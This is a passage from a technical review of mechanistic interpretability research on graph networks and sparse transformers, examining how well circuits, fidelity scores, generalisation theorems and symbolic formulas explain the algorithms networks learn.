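Two observations suggested this method. First, some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use) in the second layer focus on edges at the current node, and others on edges at the target. In the model with four heads, one head of the first type had an average attention of 0.75 for edges at the current node and 0.03 for other edges. Second, Cohen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the distances between edges inside the model, after the first layer, and the distances in the spectral positions. They then ran the method without the model, and it solved 99.32% of the test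 problems.

The closeness of the two accuracies is only weak evidence that the model uses this method. The model failed on 0.58% of the problems and the method on 0.68%, so both were right on at least 98.7%, even if they never failed on the same problem. An ordinary breadth-first search, which is always right, would match the model's accuracy about as well. Checking whether the model and the method fail on the same graphs would be more informative.

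The 99.32% figure also depends on the number of eigenvectors, which varied between graphs. One was enough for roughly 80% of the graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the rest. Their appendix plots the number "needed for SLN to successfully find the shortest path". If they raised the number until the answer was right, the method had help that the model did not. The number matters because adding eigenvectors can remove information the method needs. With all three eigenvectors in the example, s–a is 1.411 from a–c and s–b is 1.414, which is almost a tie.

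Cohen and colleagues did correctly predict that the model would need more internal dimensions than a graph has edges (at most 45). A model with 64 dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 failed. The smaller model succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. This supports the idea that the model stores information about every edge, though many methods besides the spectral one would require that too. The best match with the spectral positions used only four eigenvectors, so the spectral method alone doesn't explain the need for so many dimensions.

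Cohen and colleagues report no interventions on the model's activations. One could move one edge's position towards the target and see whether the model then chooses that edge. Without such a test, there is fairly good evidence that the model places nearby edges close together, but much weaker evidence that it chooses its path by the proposed rule. The transformer is therefore not legible in the way the ten-connection circuit is.

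The absence of dynamic programming is less surprising given that paths could have up to nine edges, and a model that carried out one Bellman-Ford step per layer would get only two steps before it had to choose its first move. Attention, by contrast, can connect distant parts of a graph in a single layer. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work in which six-layer transformers trained on paths in binary trees did learn a method that repeats from layer to layer. The comparison with graph networks shows that the same problem can lead to very different internal methods, but not which condition was responsible, because the architecture, training data, output and penalty all differ.

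### How much there was to discover

One could argue that the graph networks had almost nothing to learn, because the architecture and the training data supplied most of the algorithm and each layer only had to add two numbers and pass on the result. The theorem implies that the training design had already determined which algorithm a network close to the lowest loss would contain.

The two-layer network needed only ten of its 18,240 connections. It could have used the others to fit the training graphs differently, and networks trained without the penalty did learn other solutions. With the penalty, He and colleagues found the sparse solution from all five starting points they tried.

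These arguments are about different questions. The researchers chose the algorithm, so its presence in the network is little evidence of what networks learn by themselves. Training still had to find a suitable arrangement of weights among the many that fit the data. Its success is a real result, though it depended on the penalty.

The comparison learned without self-loops and the reuse of the distance for reachability are the better evidence of discovery, because nobody designed them in advance. Each uses a few weights.

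A stronger test would let the network choose among several operations. Each layer could compute the minimum, maximum and sum of its messages and pass all three to the update function. Bellman-Ford needs only the minimum, so if the penalty removed the connections from the other two, the network would have learned to use the minimum in training instead of having it built into the architecture.

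## Transfer to other graph algorithms

He and colleagues also studied a network that performs seven graph tasks with one shared set of weights, which it learned from random graphs. This network had almost none of the advantages of the shortest-path networks. They used MINAR to find circuits in it, but nobody has yet interpreted those circuits as the steps of an algorithm. Wittig and colleagues studied other algorithms theoretically, asking when a network that fits a finite set of small graphs must also be accurate on large ones.

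### Seven tasks in one network

In five of the tasks, the network receives a marked source node and must output each node's predecessor in a tree grown from that source. These tasks are breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the same shortest paths as Bellman-Ford but settles nodes in order of their distance from the source. Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all nodes at the lowest total weight, by repeatedly adding the lightest edge that reaches a new node.

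The other two tasks, finding articulation points and finding bridges, have no source node. An articulation point is a node whose removal would disconnect the graph, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would do so. In all seven tasks, each node also has a position, a number between 0 and 1 that differs from node to node.

| Task | Inputs besides positions | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
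|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Source | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | Source | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra | Source, edge weights | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim | Source, edge weights | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Bellman-Ford | Source, edge weights | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Articulation points | None | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | None | 78.68% | 88.22% |

Each task has its own linear encoder, which turns the inputs into features, and its own linear decoder for the answer. Between them sits a processor that all seven tasks share, a two-layer graph network that runs repeatedly. One of its layers computes

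h′(v) = f( h(v) + max over u in N(v) of ReLU( h(u) + W·e(u, v) ) ),

where e(u, v) holds the encoded edge features, W is a matrix and f is a feedforward network with two weight matrices. The processor has 99,712 connections, more than five times as many as the two-layer shortest-path network.

He and colleagues trained it on 10,000 random graphs per task, each with 4 to 16 nodes, and tested it on graphs with 80 nodes. Only breadth-first search was almost as accurate on the larger graphs. On depth-first search, the network was right at about a third of the nodes, compared with roughly one in seven for picking a neighbour at random on these graphs.

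Accuracy on the two tasks without a source rose on the larger graphs, but this may reflect how the graphs were generated rather than success at the tasks. He and colleagues used an edge probability of log n/n, which gives nodes more neighbours as n grows. By a rough calculation, one edge in six is a bridge at 16 nodes and one in forty at 80. If accuracy means the share of edges classified correctly, a network that always answered "not a bridge" would score about 83% and 97%, more than the trained network did at either size.

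### Fidelity scores

To find a circuit for each task, He and colleagues corrupted 128 new graphs of 16 nodes by setting every input feature to zero, then ran the same search that recovered the ten-connection circuit. They judged each circuit by two fidelity scores. Positive fidelity (Fid+) is the share of predictions that change when the circuit is deleted, so a necessary circuit has a high Fid+. Negative fidelity (Fid−) is the share that change when everything except the circuit is deleted, so a sufficient circuit has a low Fid−.

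The formulas printed in the paper give the opposite, because they define each score as 1 minus the share of nodes where the two predictions *differ*. A circuit whose removal changed every answer would therefore have a Fid+ of 0. The surrounding text and the caption of the fidelity plots contradict this, as does the code in PyTorch Geometric, the software library that He and colleagues used. Its *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* subtracts the share of predictions that are *equal*. The "≠" in both formulas should evidently be "=".

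*GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of graph networks, combines the two into a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. If deleting a circuit changes 90% of the predictions and keeping it alone changes 20%, the score is

2 · 0.9 · 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.85.

If keeping only the circuit also changes 90%, the score falls to 0.18, so a circuit that is necessary but useless on its own scores poorly. With the signs as printed, a circuit that did nothing would score near 1.

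The faithfulness score does not account for circuit size. The entire network, taken as its own circuit, would score very well, so a score is meaningful only alongside the circuit's number of connections. The score also compares the circuit with the full network, not with the correct answers, so a circuit that reproduces all the network's mistakes in depth-first search can be perfectly faithful.

On most tasks, ranking connections by weight size found worse circuits than the other methods did. This ranking is the same for every task, so it can't pick out the connections that matter for a particular one. The simple gradient method, the only one that had missed the ten-connection circuit, often beat the attribution scores here. He et al. call this surprising and do not explain it.

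### What overlapping circuits share

He and colleagues then compared the circuits built from the 500 highest-ranked connections for each task. Each circuit contains less than 1% of the processor, even including the paths needed to complete it. To measure overlap, they divided the total absolute weight of the connections that two circuits share by the total absolute weight of the connections in either circuit. For example, if two circuits each have a total weight of 10 and the connections they share have a weight of 6, their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

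The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped considerably, and so did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. Chance can't account for the overlap, since two random sets, each containing 1% of the connections, would share only about 1% of their members. A computer scientist would expect both groups. The standard methods for finding articulation points and bridges, for example, rely on depth-first search.

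Shared inputs might account for much of the overlap, though. An attribution score is zero for any connection whose value stays the same when the input is corrupted. Only Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford have edge weights to corrupt, so only their circuits should include the connections that bring edge weights into the processor. This alone would make the three circuits overlap, whatever the network does with the weights afterwards. It would also fit the finding that the attribution methods showed this group's overlap more strongly than the simple gradient did.

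The second group is harder to explain by its inputs. Depth-first search has the same inputs and the same kind of output as breadth-first search, yet its circuit resembles those for articulation points and bridges, two tasks that have no source. This is some evidence that the three tasks share a computation, but their circuits may overlap only because they all contain the connections that carry positions. Positions are the only feature that articulation points and bridges have, and depth-first search presumably uses them to choose which neighbour to visit first.

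Within the first group, Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford are different procedures, but the two tasks have the same output, which is predecessors on shortest paths. The network's accuracy on them differs by about one percentage point. We should expect the network to use one computation for both tasks, so the overlap doesn't show that two algorithms share a part.

Prim's algorithm compares single edges rather than whole paths, but its answers often agree with those for shortest paths. On the four-node graph from earlier (s–a of weight 4, s–b of weight 1, a–b of weight 2 and a–c of weight 1), the shortest-path tree and the minimum spanning tree have the same edges. If a–b had weight 3.5, the predecessor of a would be s for shortest paths, because 4 is less than 1 + 3.5, but b for Prim, because 3.5 is less than 4. Graphs where the two answers differ could show whether the overlapping connections add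 up distances or only compare edges.

Another experiment would be to run one task through another task's circuit, keeping the first task's encoder and decoder. If Bellman-Ford's circuit solved Dijkstra's task as well as Dijkstra's own circuit did, the two tasks would share more than their inputs. He et al. report deletions only within each task.

They suggest that overlap may explain why networks sometimes learn related tasks better together, as *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* found for shortest paths and reachability. They did not train separate networks on the seven tasks, so we don't know whether sharing helped this one. (Their reachability shortcut is a reminder that tasks can also share connections in a way that makes one of them fragile.)

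The main gap is that nobody has explained what any of these circuits does. In the ten-connection circuit, every weight had a role, and one could predict the output on a given graph by hand. The circuits for the seven tasks have hundreds of connections each, and no theorem establishes how small they could be. Nobody has identified a neuron that holds a distance or marks a visited node. For Bellman-Ford, the network is wrong at more than one node in six on the larger graphs, so its circuit can't be an exact version of the algorithm.

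### When small graphs are enough

Nerem and colleagues proved their guarantee only for Bellman-Ford. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wittig and colleagues look for conditions that would cover many algorithms.

The argument starts from a measure of distance between inputs, where an input is a graph together with one of its nodes. For any positive distance r, there must be a finite set of examples such that every possible input is within r of at least one of them. Each network must also have a number B, computable from its weights, such that its output changes by at most B times the change in its input. The target algorithm must have a corresponding bound, B*, and networks whose B is no larger than B* must be able to approximate the target arbitrarily closely.

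Training then uses a set of examples such that every input is within r of at least one of them, and the loss adds a penalty η · ReLU(B − B*). Let x be an input outside the training set and x′ the nearest example. The network's output can't change much between x and x′, because the penalty limits B. The network is nearly right at x′, because the training error is small. The correct answer can't change much between x′ and x either. Adding these three differences bounds the error at x.

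By the theorem, the error is below ε if r = ε/(6(1 + B*)) and the loss is below both ε/(3N) and εη/(6(1 + B*)), where N is the number of examples. For instance, if the inputs were just the numbers from 0 to 1, with B* = 1 and ε = 0.12, then r would be 0.01, and 50 evenly spaced examples with a loss below both 0.0008 and 0.01η would be enough.

Finitely many graphs can come close to graphs of every size if the network takes minima, because its output then depends on which kinds of neighbours a node has, not how many. If estimates and edge weights lie in a bounded range, we can divide the possible pairs into, say, ten groups of similar pairs. A neighbourhood is then described by which of the ten groups occur in it, which allows at most 1,024 cases, however many neighbours the node has. With a second layer, the groups must also describe each neighbour's own neighbourhood, so there are far more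 cases. The number stays finite, but the general theorem only proves that a suitable training set exists. Wittig and colleagues say that constructing one may take a lot of computation.

The conditions are sufficient. The abstract on the conference's website calls them necessary, but the theorem does not show that. An algorithm that violates them might still be learnable, though showing this would take a different argument.

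### Which algorithms qualify

K steps of Bellman-Ford satisfy the conditions, and so does any problem that can be converted into a shortest-path problem of fixed depth. Wittig and colleagues use the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items that fits a weight limit. Suppose one item has weight 1 and value 3, another has weight 2 and value 4, and the limit is 2. The problem becomes a graph in which node (i, j) represents having considered i items and used weight j. Skipping an item corresponds to an edge of weight 0, and taking it corresponds to an edge whose weight is minus the item's value.

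| Choice | Path | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither item | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | 0 |
| First item | (0,0), (1,1), (2,1) | −3 |
| Second item | (0,0), (1,0), (2,2) | −4 |

Taking both items would use a weight of 3, which exceeds the limit, so the graph has no edge for it. The shortest path has length −4, so the best value is 4. The network needs one layer per item, so the guarantee covers any weight limit but only a fixed number of items. Someone also has to build the graph first, and that step takes most of the ingenuity.

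Another example, PageRank, seems to contain a mistake. PageRank scores the importance of web pages by passing each page's score to its neighbours. The printed formula gives each node 1 − ξ plus ξ times the weighted *average* of its neighbours' scores, where ξ is a constant between 0 and 1. All scores start at 1, and an average of ones is 1, so every node on every graph keeps a score of 1. The standard version divides each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own number of links and adds up the results. There, a node's score can grow without limit as it gains neighbours, which the theorem's conditions do not allow.

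Minimum spanning trees are also a harder case than one would expect from the abstract. Their total weight can grow with the graph. For example, a path of n nodes with edges of weight 1 has total weight n − 1. But a target that satisfies the theorem's conditions must be bounded, because its value is always within B*·r of its value at one of finitely many examples. The general guarantee therefore can't cover the total weight of minimum spanning trees on graphs of every size, unless the edge weights shrink as the graphs grow.

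### Graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

Spanning trees have a second problem that more training data wouldn't solve. Message passing gives two nodes the same features if they start out alike and their neighbourhoods look alike at every step. The Weisfeiler-Leman test, a classical procedure for comparing graphs, makes this precise by repeatedly recolouring each node according to its neighbours' colours. A standard graph network can't distinguish nodes that the test leaves the same colour.

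On a ring of six nodes with equal edge weights, all nodes get the same colour, so without a marked source the network has to output the same distance everywhere. Marking the source solves this for shortest paths but is not enough for minimum spanning trees. For example, a marked source can be joined to six nodes by edges of weight 10, with the six connected by edges of weight 1 either as a ring or as two separate triangles. In both graphs, each of the six has two light edges to nodes like itself and one heavy edge to the source, so their colours are the same. However, the minimum spanning tree has five light edges and one heavy edge in the ring graph, for a total weight of 15, and four light and two heavy edges in the triangle graph, for a total weight of 24.

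Wittig and colleagues prove that standard graph networks can't approximate the shortest-path distance from an unmarked source or the weight of a minimum spanning tree. They also prove that marking one node is not enough for the spanning tree. An architecture that repeats its computation with each node marked in turn can approximate the tree's weight. In the example, marking one of the six nodes tells the two graphs apart, because its two light neighbours are joined to each other in the triangle but not in the ring.

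Without node positions, the same obstacle would affect three of the seven tasks. Prim's algorithm connects one of the six nodes directly to the source in the ring and two in the triangles, but the network would have to treat all six alike. It also couldn't always detect bridges or articulation points, because two triangles joined by an edge get the same colours as two squares that share an edge, and only the first graph has either. Positions remove the obstacle by making every node different, so the impossibility results don't explain the network's low accuracy on Prim's algorithm.

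### Three paths for two steps

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues replace the general theorem's unknown training set with an explicit set of K + 1 paths, each with K edges. In one path, the first node starts at a large value x and all edges have weight 0. In each of the others, the first node starts at 0 and a single edge has weight x. The correct output at the last node is always x. If a K-layer min-aggregation network gets within ε ≤ 1/2 of the lowest possible loss, its output at every node of every graph with non-negative weights is within ε(d + 1) of the correct K-step distance d.

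The penalty is a weighted version of L1 that counts each weight once for every part of a path's length that passes through it. In a two-layer network with one matrix per inner function, the starting estimate passes through four weights, the first edge through four and the second edge through two. All three pass through the last weight, so the penalty counts it three times.

Under plain L1, rescaling the stored distances could lower the total, but this change prevents that. Each route has to multiply its input by 1, and positive numbers whose product is 1 have the smallest sum when they all equal 1. The exact solution with the smallest total, 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, therefore stores distances at their true scale, whereas the minimum under plain L1 was at a scale of about 0.57.

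The theorem requires very large constants. With two matrices per inner function and two steps, η must be at least 4e²⁰, or about 1.9 billion, and x at least 93 billion. Wittig and colleagues write that both grow exponentially in K, but the exponent in their formula, m(K² + 3K) for m matrices, grows with the square of K. They outline ways around these requirements. Their penalty comparison used η = 0.1, so it tests whether the weighted penalty is useful in practice rather than the theorem as stated.

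The evidence for transfer to other algorithms is entirely theoretical. All the experiments concern shortest paths, with two or three Bellman-Ford steps, and none involve knapsack problems or spanning trees. The test error stayed below 0.004 on all three kinds of test graph when the source was marked. Wittig and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss.

### Guarantees about outputs and about mechanism

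The general theorem constrains only the network's outputs. Its penalty limits how strongly the output responds to the input, and very different sets of weights can have the same bound. A network could satisfy the theorem while spreading each addition over dozens of neurons or computing the answer by a method unlike the algorithm's. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy on large graphs without identifying a specific mechanism for an interpretability researcher to look for.

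The refined Bellman-Ford theorem is also stated as a bound on outputs, but its proof restricts the weights. Near the minimum, biases and negative weights have almost no effect, and each edge's multiplier is at least about 1. At the exact minimum, the network uses only one neuron per layer, because splitting the computation between neurons raises the penalty, as with plain L1. This is the hand-made Bellman-Ford network, now with every non-zero weight equal to 1.

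Researchers can also fix part of the mechanism before training. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) train a group of feedforward networks on the instructions that a single node follows, then use them as the update function of a graph network. They prove that, with high probability, a small training set is enough for the graph network to execute the whole algorithm without error, if the number of neighbours and the numerical precision are limited. Unlike the guarantees based on a low loss, this one covers the training itself, using a theory of how very wide networks learn. It applies to breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and even depth-first search, the task on which the seven-task network did worst. But the instructions serve as labels, so the networks only learn how to carry out steps they are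 given.

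## Transfer to tasks without a known algorithm

For most tasks people give neural networks, nobody could write down the steps. A network that sorts scientific papers by topic, predicts the forces between particles or continues a piece of text may well contain an algorithm, but there is no known version to compare with its weights.

### What the known algorithm supplied

Bellman-Ford guided the choice of architecture and training graphs in the shortest-path studies, and the researchers also knew from it which circuit to expect, down to its ten connections. They knew how to corrupt an input because a Bellman-Ford step uses only estimates and edge weights, so changing both disables the whole calculation. They could also compute the correct answer for any graph, including one designed to expose a suspected shortcut. Researchers studying other tasks have only some of these advantages.

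| | Sorting papers by topic | Predicting simulated forces | Continuing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected circuit | None | A formula, if somebody knows the law | None |
| Corrupted inputs | Easy to make, but nobody knows what they disable | The same | Pairs of nearly identical texts, for narrow questions |
| Correct answers on new inputs | Only where people have labelled papers | For anything the simulator can run | Only for questions with one right answer |

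He and colleagues note that a corruption has to target the behaviour of interest. This was easy for networks trained only on algorithms, but they expect it to be harder when the algorithm is part of a larger task. Suppose a network predicts delivery times from a road map and computes shortest paths as one step. Setting every road length to zero would disable that step, but also anything else that uses road lengths, such as an estimate of how often the driver has to stop. The search would then return the connections used for both calculations.

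A corruption can also change too little of the input to reveal the whole circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied how language models track whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the variable's starting value. Patching activations from one prompt into the other would have missed the part of the network that copies the variable's name, because the name is the same in both. They instead replaced each deleted activation with its average over the training data.

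The deletion tests for sufficient and necessary circuits don't require a known algorithm, because the full network's output can replace the correct answer, as it did for the seven-task network. But a circuit can pass both tests even if no one knows what it computes.

### Force laws in the messages of a graph network

Physics is the easiest of the three settings because a simulator can supply correct answers. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles under several force laws and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. Each particle was a node connected to all the others. The networks summed the messages arriving at each node, just as the net force on a particle is the sum of the individual forces acting on it.

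Cranmer and colleagues gave an argument for why the messages should turn out to be forces. Leave mass aside, and suppose the network is exactly right for any number of particles. With one neighbour, the update function f must turn the message e₁ into the force F₁. With two neighbours, it must turn e₁ + e₂ into F₁ + F₂. Therefore

f(e₁ + e₂) = f(e₁) + f(e₂),

which makes f linear. If a message also has exactly as many components as a force, f can be inverted, and the message is the force in different coordinates. The coordinates themselves are arbitrary, because mixing them before a sum does no harm. (Mixing them before a minimum does, which is why single neurons meant something in the shortest-path networks.)

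The standard network had 100 numbers per message, far more than it takes to represent a force. Cranmer and colleagues tried two main ways of reducing this. One was a bottleneck, which limited each message to two or three numbers to match the dimensions of the simulation. The other was an L1 penalty on the values that nodes send, whereas the shortest-path studies penalized the weights. The function that computes the messages had two hidden layers of 300 neurons, which nobody tried to interpret.

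The test for whether the messages were forces used the two or three message components that varied most. It measured the fraction of their variation that a linear combination of the true force components could explain, where 1 means all of it. The prediction errors are comparable only within a row.

| System | Standard: match, error | Bottleneck: match, error | L1: match, error |
|---|---|---|---|
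| Springs, 2D | 0.032, 0.047 | 1.000, 0.046 | 1.000, 0.045 |
| 1/r² attraction, 3D | 0.002, 4.0 | 0.994, 3.6 | 0.977, 3.4 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013, 1.2 | 0.980, 0.99 | 0.002, 0.94 |

The three spring networks predict almost equally well, yet only two of them have messages that match the forces. For charges, the L1 network has the lowest error and the worst match. Without the true force law, a researcher would see only the errors and might pick that network as the one to interpret. (A low match doesn't prove that the force is absent, since the network may have spread it over components that the test ignored.)

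Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to describe the strongest message component. The search combines operations such as addition, division and powers at random, keeps the combinations that fit well, and weighs accuracy against length. For the two-dimensional springs it found, after tidying,

message ≈ (0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy)·(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between two particles and r is their distance. The simulated springs had a natural length of 1. For two particles side by side at that distance, the formula gives 0. At distance 2 it gives 0.60 · 2 · ½ = 0.60, and at distance 3 it gives 1.20, so doubling the stretch doubles the force, as it should for a spring. The search didn't succeed for every network, and it had some help. The researchers supplied r as a ready-made input, so the search didn't have to find the formula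 for distance.

Later studies extended the method. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a follow-up study trained a network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, planets and large moons and recovered a force law equivalent to Newton's. *SymTorch* (2026) replaced the bottleneck with gradual pruning, which removes the need to know the number of dimensions beforehand, and reported comparable results on four systems. The study most similar to the shortest-path work is *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025). It trained a network with L1 regularization on graphs of only two nodes, then fitted formulas to the aggregation and update functions, and recovered a standard rule for simulating flow between neighbouring cells. In all three cases, the researchers could recognise success because they already knew the law.

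### A formula that nobody knew beforehand

The 2020 study also included a problem with no known law. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict the density around each halo from the halos nearby. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos, each joined to an average of about 71 neighbours. With the L1 penalty, only one component of the messages seemed to carry information.

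The resulting formula adds up a contribution from each neighbour that grows with the neighbour's mass and shrinks with its distance, then adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearer and heavier neighbours count for more, but they left explaining other features of the formula for later work.

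They also repeated the procedure without the fifth of the halos in the densest surroundings, and used those as a test.

| | Error on halos used for fitting | Error on the densest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

Cranmer and colleagues present this as evidence that simple formulas generalise better, which is good news for astronomers. But the two rows differ, so the formula does not describe the network accurately. The network had learned something more, which helped on familiar halos and hurt on dense ones, and the search for a short formula discarded it. Predictions of the network's behaviour in dense regions based on the formula would be badly wrong.

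The ten-connection circuit was also slightly more accurate than its full network, but the difference was tiny, and every number in the circuit was one of the network's own weights. A formula fitted to inputs and outputs isn't built from those weights, so it needs a separate check. The researcher replaces the message function with the formula and compares the network's new outputs with its old ones instead of with the data.

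### Attention maps for classifying documents

*Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks where even the form of the answer is unknown. It uses seven collections of linked documents, including scientific papers joined by citations and web pages joined by links. The network must assign each document to a class, such as a research topic. Each collection is a single graph, with some nodes held back for testing, so nobody can generate a new graph with correct labels.

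El and colleagues used transformers with one or two layers, in which each node takes a weighted average over other nodes. They combined these attention weights into a single matrix by averaging the heads within each layer and multiplying the matrices of successive layers. If node i gives node j a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, and j gives k a weight of 0.4 in layer 1, then i draws on k through j with a weight of 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. They kept only the largest entries, about as many as the original graph has edges, and computed an F1 score for how well these matched the real edges, where 100% is a perfect match.

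The network scored below 4% on every collection when each node could attend to every other node with no preference for neighbours. With a built-in preference for nearby nodes, it scored between 28% and 86%.

Both results follow largely from the design. As El and colleagues define it, the unrestricted network receives the words in each document but no information about the links, so it could match the links only by predicting them from the words. On Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers, randomly chosen edges would score about 0.14%, and the unrestricted network scored between 0.13% and 0.38%. The other network scored higher because its designers gave it information about which nodes were close.

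In the attention maps of the unrestricted networks, a few nodes received strong attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the network classifies a document by comparing it with these "reference nodes". In the networks that preferred neighbours, most nodes attended mainly to themselves. The two kinds of network had similar accuracy on web pages from the University of Wisconsin (81% and 78% with two layers and two heads), but they may have reached it by different methods.

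An attention map falls well short of an algorithm because it shows where information could come from, but not what a node sends or what the receiver does with it. An equivalent map for the four-node graph would show that node a draws on s, b and c, but not that it adds edge weights and takes a minimum. The map also leaves out the direct route by which each node keeps its own features from one layer to the next, so a document could attend only to reference nodes and still be classified entirely from its own words.

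El and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying attention matrices ignores the non-linear operations between layers, and they report no interventions. A simple intervention would be to replace the features of one reference node with those of a document from another class. If the network compares documents with reference nodes, this should change predictions across the graph, while the same change to an ordinary node should have very little effect.

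### Small circuits in language models

Gao and colleagues came closest to repeating the shortest-path result on a task without a reference algorithm. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each update they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. By the end, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. This method fixes the number of non-zero weights directly, so it is closer than the L1 penalty to the L0 count in the theorem for deep networks.

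They then wrote 20 small tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other neuron was frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary (dense) model that was equally good at predicting code. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

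The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, whose sign determines which mark the model writes.

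The circuit for nested lists determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two, since a list inside another list needs two. An attention head averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. A programmer would instead keep a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.

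An average doesn't determine a count, since two opening brackets among 20 words and symbols give the same average as one among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long nested list would dilute the average until the model closed only one bracket, and the full model did so. They also got it to close two brackets after a flat list by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had reverse-engineered.

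Like the reachability shortcut, this rule was unintended and works until one quantity leaves its usual range. In this case, however, the researchers used their interpretation to choose new inputs, and the full model failed on them as predicted.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect this kind of model ever to match the strongest dense ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between the two. Changing the quotation-mark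 feature in the sparse model then changed the dense model's choice of mark, though they call these results preliminary.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It tested the Python model, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. Explaining weights individually matters because one weight can do different things in different circuits, so explaining it for one task may not explain it for another.

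### How far the method travels

Sparsity can be imposed on any network, but its effect on accuracy depends on the task. It improved accuracy on shortest paths, which have an exact sparse solution, and in most of the particle simulations. Python code has no known solution of that kind, and a model with fewer weights predicts it less accurately. No theorem gives the smallest possible circuit for closing a string, so a circuit of nine connections may not be the smallest, and the loss cannot show whether it is.

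The deletion tests transfer more easily, but they cover only the inputs a researcher tries. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter for other code, and some of the circuit's neurons respond to other things elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, in which supposedly irrelevant neurons take values from other inputs instead of a fixed average.

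Recognising the algorithm is the step that depends most on people. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. They were confident in their account of string closing and fairly confident in that of nested lists, but only partly explained how the model tracks a variable's type. For the nested lists, they had to remove some redundant parts by hand and rescale others to compensate. Nobody has yet interpreted the seven-task circuits, even though textbooks describe all seven algorithms.

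An interpretation of a network can still be tested when the correct answers are unknown. It predicts what the network will output, right or wrong, which can be checked by running the network. The bracket experiment worked this way, and the same approach would suit the reference nodes or the dark-matter formula.

But someone has to think of the interpretation first, and more complex behaviour is likely to need larger circuits. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and perhaps readable only with automated help. They also consider a worse possibility, that such models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Sparse training would then still produce circuits that pass the deletion tests, but those circuits would contain no short rule.
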